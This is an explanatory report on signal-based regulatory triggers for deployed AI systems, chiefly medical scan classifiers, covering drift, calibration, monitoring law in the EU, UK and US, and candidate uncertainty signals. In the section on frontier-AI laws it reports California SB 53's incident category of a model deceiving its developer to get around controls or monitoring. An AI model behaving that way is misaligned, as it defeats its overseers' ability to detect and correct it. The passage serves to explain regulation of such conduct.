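# Using model uncertainty and anomaly signals as regulatory triggers for deployed AI systems

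## What a signal-based trigger is

A signal-based trigger is a rule that attaches a regulatory consequence to a measurement of an AI system in everyday use. The measurement, called the signal, might be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, or a figure for how unusual its recent inputs are. When the signal reaches a set value, called the threshold, the rule requires a response, such as a report to a regulator, an audit, or a limit on further use. The hope is that someone with authority will examine the system before much harm has built up.

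Approval tests measure a system only on the day of the test and on the test data. They cannot show how it will perform after hospitals replace their scanners, software gets updates, or the mix of patients changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

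An invented example illustrates the parts of a trigger. A company (the provider) sells a classifier that sorts hospital scans into normal and suspicious. Forty hospital sites (the deployers) each use it on 1,000 cases a week. The classifier got 5% of cases wrong at approval, and the regulator has decided to intervene if the error rate reaches 8%. Each week, every site has experts check 100 of its cases, chosen at random.

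When the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the number of wrong answers across the 40 sites rises from 2,000 a week to 3,200. Nobody sees all 1,200 additional errors in one place. A single site goes from 50 errors a week to 80 among a thousand patients, and 92% of its answers are still right.

### Error, uncertainty and anomaly

An error signal compares the system's answers with the ground truth, meaning the right answer for each case. In the hospital example, the experts' verdicts serve as ground truth. Only 4,000 of the 40,000 weekly cases have a verdict, so the error signal can be computed only for these labelled cases.

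Ground truth can also arrive very late. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Google system that reads mammograms for the UK's National Health Service. To find out which women had cancer, they used records from up to 39 months after the scan, since a tumour may be found between two screening rounds or only at the next one. When they ran the system at 12 London sites, they could not wait that long, so they monitored the recall rate, the share of women whom the system would call back for further tests. That rate is available almost at once, but it does not show whether the recalls were justified.

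An uncertainty signal comes from the system's own output. Most classifiers attach a score to each answer that can be read as confidence, so a score of 0.9 for "suspicious" is supposed to mean a 90% chance that the scan is suspicious. No expert has to review the cases, so the signal covers all 1,000 at a site. Its usefulness depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the classifier gives 200 of a site's weekly answers at 90% confidence, about 20 of them should be wrong. If 40 are wrong, the classifier is overconfident, and an alarm based on its uncertainty will go off too late or never.

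Good calibration does not follow from good performance in other respects. The mammography system ranked cases very well during the London trial, yet Kelly and colleagues report that its score was not perfectly calibrated as a probability of disease. (Papers on screening also use "calibration" for something else, namely resetting the score above which a system recalls a patient. Here it always means the match between confidence and accuracy.)

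An anomaly signal measures how far recent inputs, or something computed from them, depart from a record of normal operation. It too needs no ground truth, but *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that somebody must decide what counts as normal. The signal will not detect a departure along a dimension that nobody chose to measure.

These signals can contradict one another. A new image filter on a scanner might lead the classifier to label a tumour "normal" at 97% confidence, and the uncertainty signal would not rise. An answer at 55% confidence from a perfectly calibrated classifier is still more likely to be right than wrong, so high uncertainty does not prove a mistake.

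A system can also stay accurate on unusual inputs, as one did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with a classifier for 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. When COVID-19 patients arrived in the first wave, a detector that compared images and outputs with earlier ones registered the change, with some delay. A trigger tied to that detector would have called in an auditor even though the classifier's overall ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones had hardly changed.

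*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) deliberately constructs an anomaly that cannot affect a model's answers. A neural network first turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns the list into answers. The researchers altered the list only in directions that have no effect on the last layer's output, so the answers stayed the same. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. This shows that an anomaly alarm can be statistically sound and have nothing to do with error. The result provides little evidence about clinical safety, because both classifiers in the study fell short of the researchers' own minimum accuracy.

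### Benign and harmful drift

Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and right answers. Dolin and colleagues give clinical examples of the usual types. The population a hospital serves may change, which alters the inputs. Flu becomes more common in winter, which alters how often each answer is the right one. New medical guidelines may change the right answer for the same patient.

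The type of distribution shift matters less in designing a trigger than whether the shift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should separate harmful changes from benign ones, whatever their type. In their flu example, an epidemic changes how common the disease is, but mutations and partly effective vaccines may change its symptoms at the same time, so the shift may not fit a single type. A change in prevalence alone may also be benign, because a classifier that separates sick people from healthy people well may still do so when the proportions change.

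They define harm by a tolerance. Let $R_S$ be the system's expected error on the original data, $R_T$ its expected error on the new data, and $\varepsilon$ the increase that people are willing to accept. A shift is harmful if

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon$$

and benign otherwise. In the hospital example $R_S$ is 5%, $\varepsilon$ is three percentage points, and a site at 7% has therefore drifted without harm in this technical sense, even though 20 more patients a week get a wrong answer there. Researchers still work with this definition. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise treats a shift as harmful when it pushes error too far above its nominal level.

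By that standard the COVID-19 X-rays were benign drift, although a classifier can become worse for one group of patients without much change in its average score. Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the patient mix and found that averages over all 14 conditions moved by less than 3%, while scores for single conditions were more sensitive.

Breast screening provides an example of harmful drift. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the recall rate of a commercial AI system, although neither the system nor the women being screened had changed. Cancers made up about 1% of the screened cases, so nearly all the added recalls must have been of women without cancer. However, a system that recalls more women may also miss fewer tumours, so a measure that counted only missed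 tumours might class the upgrade as benign or even as an improvement. Whether drift is harmful therefore depends on which errors the tolerance counts, and somebody has to choose them before monitoring starts.

### From signal to verification

A trigger needs seven things to work in sequence. In the hospital example they look like this:

1. **Signal.** The regulator picks the error rate at each site.
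2. **Estimate.** Nobody knows the error rate over all 1,000 cases, so each site estimates it from the 100 that experts check. Such an estimate is rough. A site whose true rate is still 5% will show eight or more errors among its 100 cases in about one week out of eight, by chance alone.
3. **Threshold.** The regulator fixes the value of the estimate that counts as an alarm. Given the roughness of the estimate, this need not be the same number as the 8% that it cares about.
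4. **Alarm.** The estimate crosses the threshold. If the site is in fact still within tolerance, this is a false alarm. If it is not, the time since the harmful shift began is the detection delay.
5. **Report.** The hospital or the company tells the regulator which site is affected, by how much and since when.
6. **Response.** Experts check more cases, or the site goes back to human readers, or the regulator orders an audit.
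7. **Verification.** Someone other than the reporting party confirms that the site measured the signal as claimed and that the response brought the error down.

The London mammography trial included much of this chain. The signal was the recall rate, estimated from about two weeks of cases, and the limit was two percentage points above the first human reader's rate. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service, compared with 3.8% for the human reader, and 12.3% at the other, compared with 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues then raised the score needed for a recall and measured again. The rate at the first service fell to 6.7%, two points above the human reader's. The rate at the second fell only to 10%, still more than five points above. They attribute the high recall rates partly to newer machines and to the use of data about eight years old to set the original threshold.

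So the sequence can work in practice, but even a prompt response may only partly succeed. In the trial, a single research team set the limit, took the measurement and made the correction, and the system did not influence any woman's care. A regulatory trigger, by contrast, has to pass through several organisations, and the one that holds the data may have reasons not to report a problem. Steps 5 and 7 are meant for that situation, and the trial did not test them.

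### How this differs from incident reporting

Incident reporting, by contrast, starts when someone notices that a patient has come to harm, or nearly has, connects the event with the AI system and files a report. This works for a dramatic failure but works badly when the error rate rises from 5% to 8%. Each additional error looks like the 50 that the site already had every week, so a doctor who sees one can't tell that the rate has changed. In cancer screening, the doctor may not see the error for three years. Dolin and colleagues say more generally that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians detect a decline in performance.

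Signals can, at least in principle, give notice of a problem earlier than incident reports do. Shen and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that begins to pass closer to pedestrians, or to take more residential streets where children may be playing. Either change can be measured before any accident, though they acknowledge that recognising such subtle signs remains an unsolved problem. A regulator would want incident reports as well, because they can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to measure, which no signal can do.

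One practitioner at a US government workshop complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the remark and is the broadest recent survey of obstacles to monitoring.

### The obstacles that NIST recorded

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this survey in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts from universities and industry, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The staff also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the workshop remarks and paper excerpts into six categories of monitoring. The category closest to the hospital example is "functionality", which covers whether a system continues to work as intended.

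The result is a list of obstacles that practitioners described, compiled from notes without naming the speakers. It does not measure how common or serious each obstacle is. It also focuses mainly on generative AI systems, which produce text or images and for which a right answer is often harder to define than for a scan. Still, four of its entries apply directly to the chain above.

The first concerns thresholds. Attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The hospital example assumes a 5% baseline and an 8% threshold. Many deployed systems have neither, and choosing a threshold is only partly a technical matter because it means deciding how many additional errors are acceptable.

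Rao and colleagues also list missing ground truth, drawing partly on Dolin and colleagues, who describe labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. Attendees reported similar problems with labels in their own work.

Drift is also hard to detect. In the Ontario X-ray experiments, the detector registered a simulated rise in the proportion of male patients once the rise reached 40% when it used samples of 4,000 images, but it never detected the rise with samples of 500. One site in the hospital example would need four weeks to collect 4,000 scans.

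The last entry is the response to an alarm. One attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who can act on a finding. In the hospital example, that could be the site, the company or the regulator. Unless a law or contract specifies which of them must act and how soon, nobody is obliged to respond when an estimate exceeds the threshold.

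## Existing legal duties and the proposals to extend them

Several laws already require companies to monitor a product after sale and to report certain problems. Most of the reporting duties begin with an event, such as a death. Only trend reporting for medical devices, in the EU and Great Britain, begins with a statistic. (Medical device law calls the provider the "manufacturer".)

| Duty | What sets it off | Who sets the threshold | Who is told | How soon |
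|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Nothing; the provider collects performance data continuously | The provider, if it wants one | No one, unless an authority requests the file | No deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | The Act | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | A statistically significant increase in incidents | The manufacturer, in its surveillance plan | National authorities | No fixed number of days |
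| Great Britain's device rules | A serious incident, or a trend as in Article 88 | The rules for incidents, the manufacturer for trends | The MHRA | For serious incidents 15, 10 or 2 days |
| US device reporting | A death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | The rules | The FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if lives are in imminent danger |

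### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems. These are systems used in listed fields such as hiring and education, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The hospital classifier would belong to the second group.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives a baseline. Neither article specifies how far accuracy may fall before someone has to act. The company in the hospital example could include an 8% threshold in its plan, but it would not have to, nor would it have to send its weekly figures to anyone.

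Article 73 requires a report only of a serious incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions in several laws and note that the EU's rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A rise in error from 5% to 8% would not qualify on its own, though a missed tumour that led to a death might if someone traced the death back to the classifier.

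Article 73 of the AI Act also limits reporting by medical device providers to breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already covers deaths and injuries.

Even someone willing to report drift would find it hard to fit into an incident form. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments. The 1,200 additional errors a week in the hospital example could count as one incident, 40 or 1,200. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but doesn't formally define them, and a gradual decline has no obvious start.

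Article 26, which binds deployers, may be a better place for a trigger. A hospital, for example, must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use, even if no one has been harmed. If the instructions specified an error rate at which the system counts as unsafe, an alarm would arguably give the hospital such a reason.

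However, suspension is a drastic response to a rough estimate. If every site had to stop after finding eight errors among its 100 checked cases, about five of the 40 sites would stop each week even if the true error rate were still 5% everywhere.

None of this affects the hospital classifier yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, so they will have no practical effect until those dates.

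### Trend reporting for medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which is already in force, defines an "incident" to include any deterioration in a device's performance, whether or not it causes harm. Article 88 requires the manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose people to unacceptable danger.

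The manufacturer compares the observed frequency with the frequency it predicted in its technical documentation. It chooses the statistical method and the observation period and records both in its surveillance plan, which must also contain "indicators and threshold values" for reassessing benefit and risk. National authorities can assess a trend themselves and order measures.

This has most of the elements of a signal-based trigger. The company behind the hospital classifier could name the error rate as its indicator, 5% as the predicted frequency and 8% as the threshold value. Under the plan, the company would then have to look for increases in the error rate and report any that met the other conditions.

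Much depends on how the company groups its data. If the true error rate is 5% and experts check 4,000 cases across the network, the observed rate will seldom exceed 5.7% by chance, so a network-wide rate of 5.8% would be statistically significant even though it is well within tolerance. Article 88's condition about benefit and risk addresses this case.

The opposite case, in which one site is at 8% and the other 39 are at 5%, is more worrying. The network average would be 5.08%, which no test would distinguish from 5% in a single week. A company that tests only the average would comply with its own plan and miss the bad site. Article 88 lets the company choose whether to test each site or only the average, and sets no deadline in days for the report.

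Great Britain has had similar rules since 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must run a surveillance system with a written plan and report trends and serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They must report a serious threat to public health within two days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within 10 days, and other serious incidents within 15 days. As in the EU, manufacturers design their own tests for trends.

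### The United States

US medical device rules give a manufacturer 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days when a reportable event requires urgent action to protect the public. A manufacturer may discover the need for that action through trend analysis, but the five-day limit still applies only if there has been a reportable event.

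A company has more scope to set a threshold in a predetermined change control plan, which it submits to the FDA with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes that the company expects to make and the tests that each change must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan for the hospital classifier might allow the company to retrain it on local scans when a site's error rate reaches 8%, and to release the new version only if its error rate on a reference set (labelled cases kept for testing) is 5% or less.

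The FDA would then have reviewed both numbers. European law does not guarantee such a review for a threshold in a surveillance plan. But the plans the FDA reviews are voluntary and govern changes to the device, so a company that never intends to change its model does not need one.

In September 2025 the FDA asked more directly about triggers. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) contains 15 questions about monitoring AI devices in everyday use, including what triggers "additional assessments and more intensive evaluation" and how companies define and respond to a decline in performance. The agency was mainly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. It took comments until 1 December 2025 and stressed that the request was neither draft guidance nor a proposed policy change.

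The FDA followed with a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, limited to devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), its options include rerunning benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and monitoring for declining performance or drift. The FDA also asked how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

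The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA could accept more doubt about a device at approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Approval would then depend partly on the monitoring plan. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is sceptical. She points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make this exchange.

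The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no legal duties. Its web page describes it as a basis for discussion only and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Comments were due by 19 October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. US law does not currently set an error rate or level of uncertainty at which the maker of a scan classifier must contact the FDA.

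### Laws on frontier AI

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both laws turn on events. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
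- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind needs no injury, so it comes closest to an early warning. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A developer might well discover reportable deception through an anomaly signal, but the law does not require developers to measure any particular signal, and a rising anomaly score would not be reportable until someone had established what the model did. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use to assess catastrophic risk, but crossing one is not in itself a reportable incident.

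The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to very large harms, such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Proposals to fill the gaps

The existing duties do not specify which quantity a company must measure, whether companies must measure it in the same way, or what must happen when it crosses a threshold. Researchers have made proposals on each.

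Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, argue that providers could use uncertainty to meet several of the AI Act's design requirements. Under Article 9, on risk management, a confidence threshold would separate answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. Under Article 12, the system would log its confidence for later review. Under Article 14, on human oversight, a person would look at the low-confidence answers. Under Article 15, confidence would stand in for accuracy on individual cases.

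One method they describe is the ensemble. The provider trains the same network $M$ times, typically five, from different random starting values. If $p_i(x)$ is the probability that network $i$ gives for scan $x$ being suspicious, the system reports the average as its answer and the variance as its uncertainty:

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i(x),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(p_i(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)^2$$

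If five networks score a scan at 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89, the mean is 0.90 and the variance is 0.0002. If they score it at 0.95, 0.30, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.90, the mean is 0.60 and the variance is about 0.10, so a person should look at the scan.

The "dilemma" in the title is about the computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. A developer whose model needs $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations would stay below the threshold with one network but exceed it with five, and so would face stricter rules because it had added a safety measure. The hospital classifier doesn't have this problem because it is not a general-purpose model.

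Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova acknowledge that nothing guarantees the quality of uncertainty estimates when the data shift. This is a more serious limitation for a trigger, because a regulator would be relying on the signal in exactly those conditions. Their proposal also concerns Articles 9 to 15, which govern how a provider designs and documents a system. It would put an uncertainty figure into the logs without requiring anyone to report it.

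*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) addresses comparability. It proposes that a public office define standard measures for each high-risk use, that providers compute them through automated audits, and that a public registry show the results. It uses self-driving cars to explain why the measure must fit the use. Miles driven without a crash mean little if the cars drive only in near-perfect conditions or switch themselves off just before a collision.

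A standard measure would close the gap in Article 88, because a company could no longer choose to average over all 40 sites. Grabowicz and colleagues intend the audits to be light enough for small developers, and they oppose mandatory licences for AI development. The drawback of keeping the audits light is that each provider audits itself, though the office writes the rules. Grabowicz and colleagues also warn that developers quickly tailor systems to a published benchmark.

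*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) goes furthest in connecting a threshold to a consequence. In its design, one component drafts an action and a separate evaluator returns three numbers: a safety score, the evaluator's uncertainty about that score, and a measure of how little auditors have examined similar cases. If either of the last two reaches its threshold, the system halts the action and queues the case for audit. Otherwise, the safety score determines the outcome.

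The running example is a hospital assistant that drafts replies to patients. A patient reports a possible side effect of a new medicine and asks whether to keep taking it. The hospital has so far verified little advice of this type, so the system holds the reply back and a reviewer takes over, regardless of the safety score.

The design specifies who acts and when, which the legal duties seldom do. But if a tenth of the hospital classifier's cases crossed a threshold, each site would have 100 cases a week to audit, as many as its experts check now. These would be the unusual and difficult cases, so they could not replace the random sample from which the site estimates its error rate. Malomgré and Simoens have shown that the software runs in two demonstration settings, one a stand-in for a clinical assistant, but they say they can't yet offer empirical evidence for every use they describe.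 The audits also stay within the organisation that runs the system, so a regulator would need a further rule to learn of them.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes applying a threshold to the system's whole record. An audit would continuously estimate the risk that the system is violating a stated limit, with intervention when that risk becomes too high. For example, a regulator would use all the checks so far to estimate the probability that a site's true error rate exceeds 8%, instead of reacting to a single bad week. Similarly, the Basel framework requires a bank to hold more capital if its risk model makes too many wrong forecasts.

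Vadlamani and colleagues argue a position without running an experiment, but they illustrate well what can go wrong if nobody fixes the measure beforehand. US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied with a different measure, the share of people marked high-risk who then did not reoffend, and by that measure the tool passed. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same data. If a trigger's legal text mentioned only "bias" or "performance", the same dispute could arise after every alarm.

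The UK government has gone further than any other towards adopting such ideas. In September 2026 its National Commission on AI regulation in healthcare made recommendations on continuous monitoring. The MHRA accepted all of them and is also testing monitoring methods in sandbox trials. Acceptance commits the regulator to a direction but places no new duty on manufacturers, who remain bound by the 2025 rules until the MHRA or Parliament turns the recommendations into requirements.

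### Objections from industry

Lawyers who advise device makers question whether regulators have the power to require monitoring. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, asks what authority the FDA would have to impose it on AI devices that it authorised without that condition. She thinks special duties for AI devices would need a change in the statute. She also notes that many of the FDA's questions seem to call for confidential information.

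Newberger's argument is strong against a new duty for AI alone, and Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new powers to carry out its ideas for monitoring devices after sale. Newberger's argument is weaker against a threshold within a duty that every device maker already has. She accepts that obligations after sale are appropriate for all devices, including AI, and that the methods of collecting the information may differ. This is hardly an issue in Europe, because the Medical Device Regulation already requires indicators and threshold values in every surveillance plan.

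Another objection is the burden such rules impose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and asks the FDA to keep the rules workable for hospitals. If an expert needs five minutes per scan, the 4,000 weekly checks in the hospital example take 333 hours, roughly the working week of nine people.

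Sidhu and colleagues observe that wider reporting duties burden regulators as well as companies, particularly if people must review each report by hand. They also give the opposing argument that broad reporting exposes harms that look trivial one at a time but are severe in total. Thirty additional errors a week at each of 40 sites would fit that description.

Some manufacturers argue more narrowly that "locked" models need no more monitoring than any other device, because their parameters stay fixed after approval. The argument has some merit. A locked model gives the same answer to the same scan every time, it can't pick up errors from new data, and no supplier can suddenly alter it. The Ontario chest X-rays from the first COVID-19 wave show that a fixed classifier can also handle unfamiliar patients.

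But an error rate is an average over the scans a model receives, so it can change when the scans do, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the hospital classifier gets 4% of scans from old machines wrong and 14% of scans from a new type of machine. Its overall error rate is 5% when a tenth of the scans come from new machines and 8% when four tenths do. The mammography upgrade that roughly tripled an AI system's recall rate is a real example. In its request for comment, the FDA also lists changes in patients, clinical practice and data inputs as possible causes of declining performance.

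Lenz explains that US quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again after release only when its design changes, yet performance can drift without a design change. She writes about generative AI, but the point applies equally to a locked classifier.

Because a locked model always gives the same answers for the same images, repeating the approval test would give the hospitals no new information. They need to test the model on new cases with known answers. A less demanding compromise would require a new check only when a site replaces a scanner or updates its software. That would have caught the mammography upgrade, but it would miss a slow change in the patient population because no specific event would prompt a check.

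## Choosing the signal

New cases with known answers give the most direct signal, but experts can check only a limited number. In the hospital example they check 100 scans a week at each site, and for the other 900 nobody finds out in time whether the classifier was right. The remaining candidate signals extract some information from those 900 scans. They differ in cost, in how much access to the system they need, and in which failures they don't detect.

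### Confidence and entropy

The cheapest candidate is top-class confidence. For each possible answer $k$, the last layer of a classifier produces a raw score $z_k$, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the top-class confidence. If the product displays the probabilities and not only the word "suspicious", a hospital can easily average this confidence over a week or count the scans that fall below 70%. The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, which is normally 1. If a classifier is overconfident, the provider can raise $T$ until confidence matches accuracy on a reference set. This correction, called temperature scaling, never changes an answer, because the largest score stays the largest.

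Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. Suppose a version of the classifier had three answers: normal, suspicious and unreadable. It gives one scan probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another scan 0.60, 0.40 and 0. Top-class confidence is 60% for both, but the entropies differ:

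$$H_1=0.6(0.511)+0.2(1.609)+0.2(1.609)=0.95$$

$$H_2=0.6(0.511)+0.4(0.916)=0.67$$

The first scan's entropy is close to the maximum for three answers, which is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, so the classifier is close to guessing among all three. For the second scan, it has at least ruled out one answer. The hospital classifier itself has only two answers, so entropy adds nothing there, because it rises whenever confidence falls and both signals rank the scans in the same order.

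Neither signal reacts to an answer that is wrong and confident. Good calibration doesn't solve this, because it is a property of averages. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can be calibrated and still uninformative if it assigns the same average confidence to every input. If the hospital classifier gave every answer 95% confidence and had a 5% error rate at approval, it would be perfectly calibrated then, but its weekly average confidence would still be 95% after the error rate had risen to 8%. A regulator considering a confidence signal therefore needs to know whether wrong answers in the approval test had lower confidence than right ones.

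### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble of five networks gives a variance as well as an average, as in the proposal for the AI Act described above. It also separates two kinds of doubt. The scan that the five networks scored at 0.95, 0.30, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.90 has an average score of 0.60, which has an entropy of 0.67. If all five had scored it at 0.60, the average and entropy would be the same, but the networks would agree completely.

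*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The paper treats this as a proxy for what the model has not learned, rather than what is unclear in the image. The divergence is $0.67-0.43=0.24$ for the five conflicting scores and zero for the five equal scores. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova link disagreement to gaps in the training data, and uncertainty shared by all the networks to ambiguous or incorrect labels. A new type of scanner should therefore increase disagreement, while a week of borderline cases should raise the entropy without much disagreement.

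An ensemble of five networks needs five rounds of training and five times the computation for each scan. Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network but runs each scan through it 10 to 50 times, switching off a random part of the network each time. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) combines the predictions of intermediate versions of a network saved during a single round of training. All three methods need access to the model, so a hospital cannot add them to a purchased product that doesn't provide it. Because the networks in an ensemble learn from the same data, they can all make the same mistake.

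### Conformal sets and abstention

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers. The provider runs the classifier on reference cases and records the probability it gave to the right answer in each one. The provider then finds the threshold that, say, 98% of those probabilities reach. If the threshold is 0.30, the set for a new scan contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. A scan with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 gets one answer, and a scan with 0.65 and 0.35 gets both. The provider has to aim higher than 95%, the classifier's own accuracy, or no set would contain two answers. As long as new scans come from the same source as the reference cases, about 98% of the sets will contain the right answer.

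The signal is the share of scans with a two-answer set. It needs labelled cases once, to set the level, and none afterwards. But the 98% holds only while new scans resemble the old ones, and the trigger is supposed to check whether they still do. Set size also adds little information when there are only two possible answers, because a two-answer set just means that top-class confidence is 70% or lower. It is more useful for a system that chooses among fifty diagnoses.

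The abstention rate is the share of cases that the system hands to a person because its confidence is below a cutoff. Many hospitals would notice a rise without any monitoring, since their staff would have more scans to read. An increase in errors raises the abstention rate only if the system has low confidence in the new wrong answers. Rabanser treats this as a question of ranking, separate from calibration, and shows that calibration alone cannot fix a system that ranks wrong answers above right ones by confidence.

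Some inputs contain less evidence than earlier ones, for instance when a technician crops a scan and cuts off part of the lung. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes this loss of evidence from the usual tests with distorted images, which still contain the answer. The cropped scan may not contain it, so the model's confidence should fall even if the image is sharp and looks ordinary. A provider has to test separately whether confidence falls when evidence is missing.

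### Changes in inputs and outputs

A classifier turns each scan into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. The provider can store the lists for the training scans and measure how far each new list is from, say, the ten nearest stored lists. If this distance rises on average, new scans are becoming less like the training scans. The method requires access to the model's internals and to a stored summary of the training data.

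Distance can mislead in both directions. The constructed X-ray anomaly described earlier moved the internal numbers without changing any answer. Lehmann and colleagues found something close to the reverse when they compared networks pre-trained on satellite pictures with networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs. They degraded the images and measured how much of the arrangement of the internal numbers survived. On a scale where 1 means no change, the satellite networks stayed at about 0.82 and the others at about 0.61, yet both groups lost about the same amount of accuracy. A distance signal on the satellite networks could therefore stay low while errors increased. The finding is a correlation across 15 networks, and one of the satellite networks did not fit the pattern.

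Researchers usually grade such detectors on how well they tell unusual inputs from ordinary ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the standard score, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random unusual input above a random ordinary one. A detector that scores 0.95 may be excellent at recognising images from a new scanner, but the score does not measure how often the classifier is wrong on those images. *Trust Issues* (2020) also concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably identify unusual inputs in tabular medical data.

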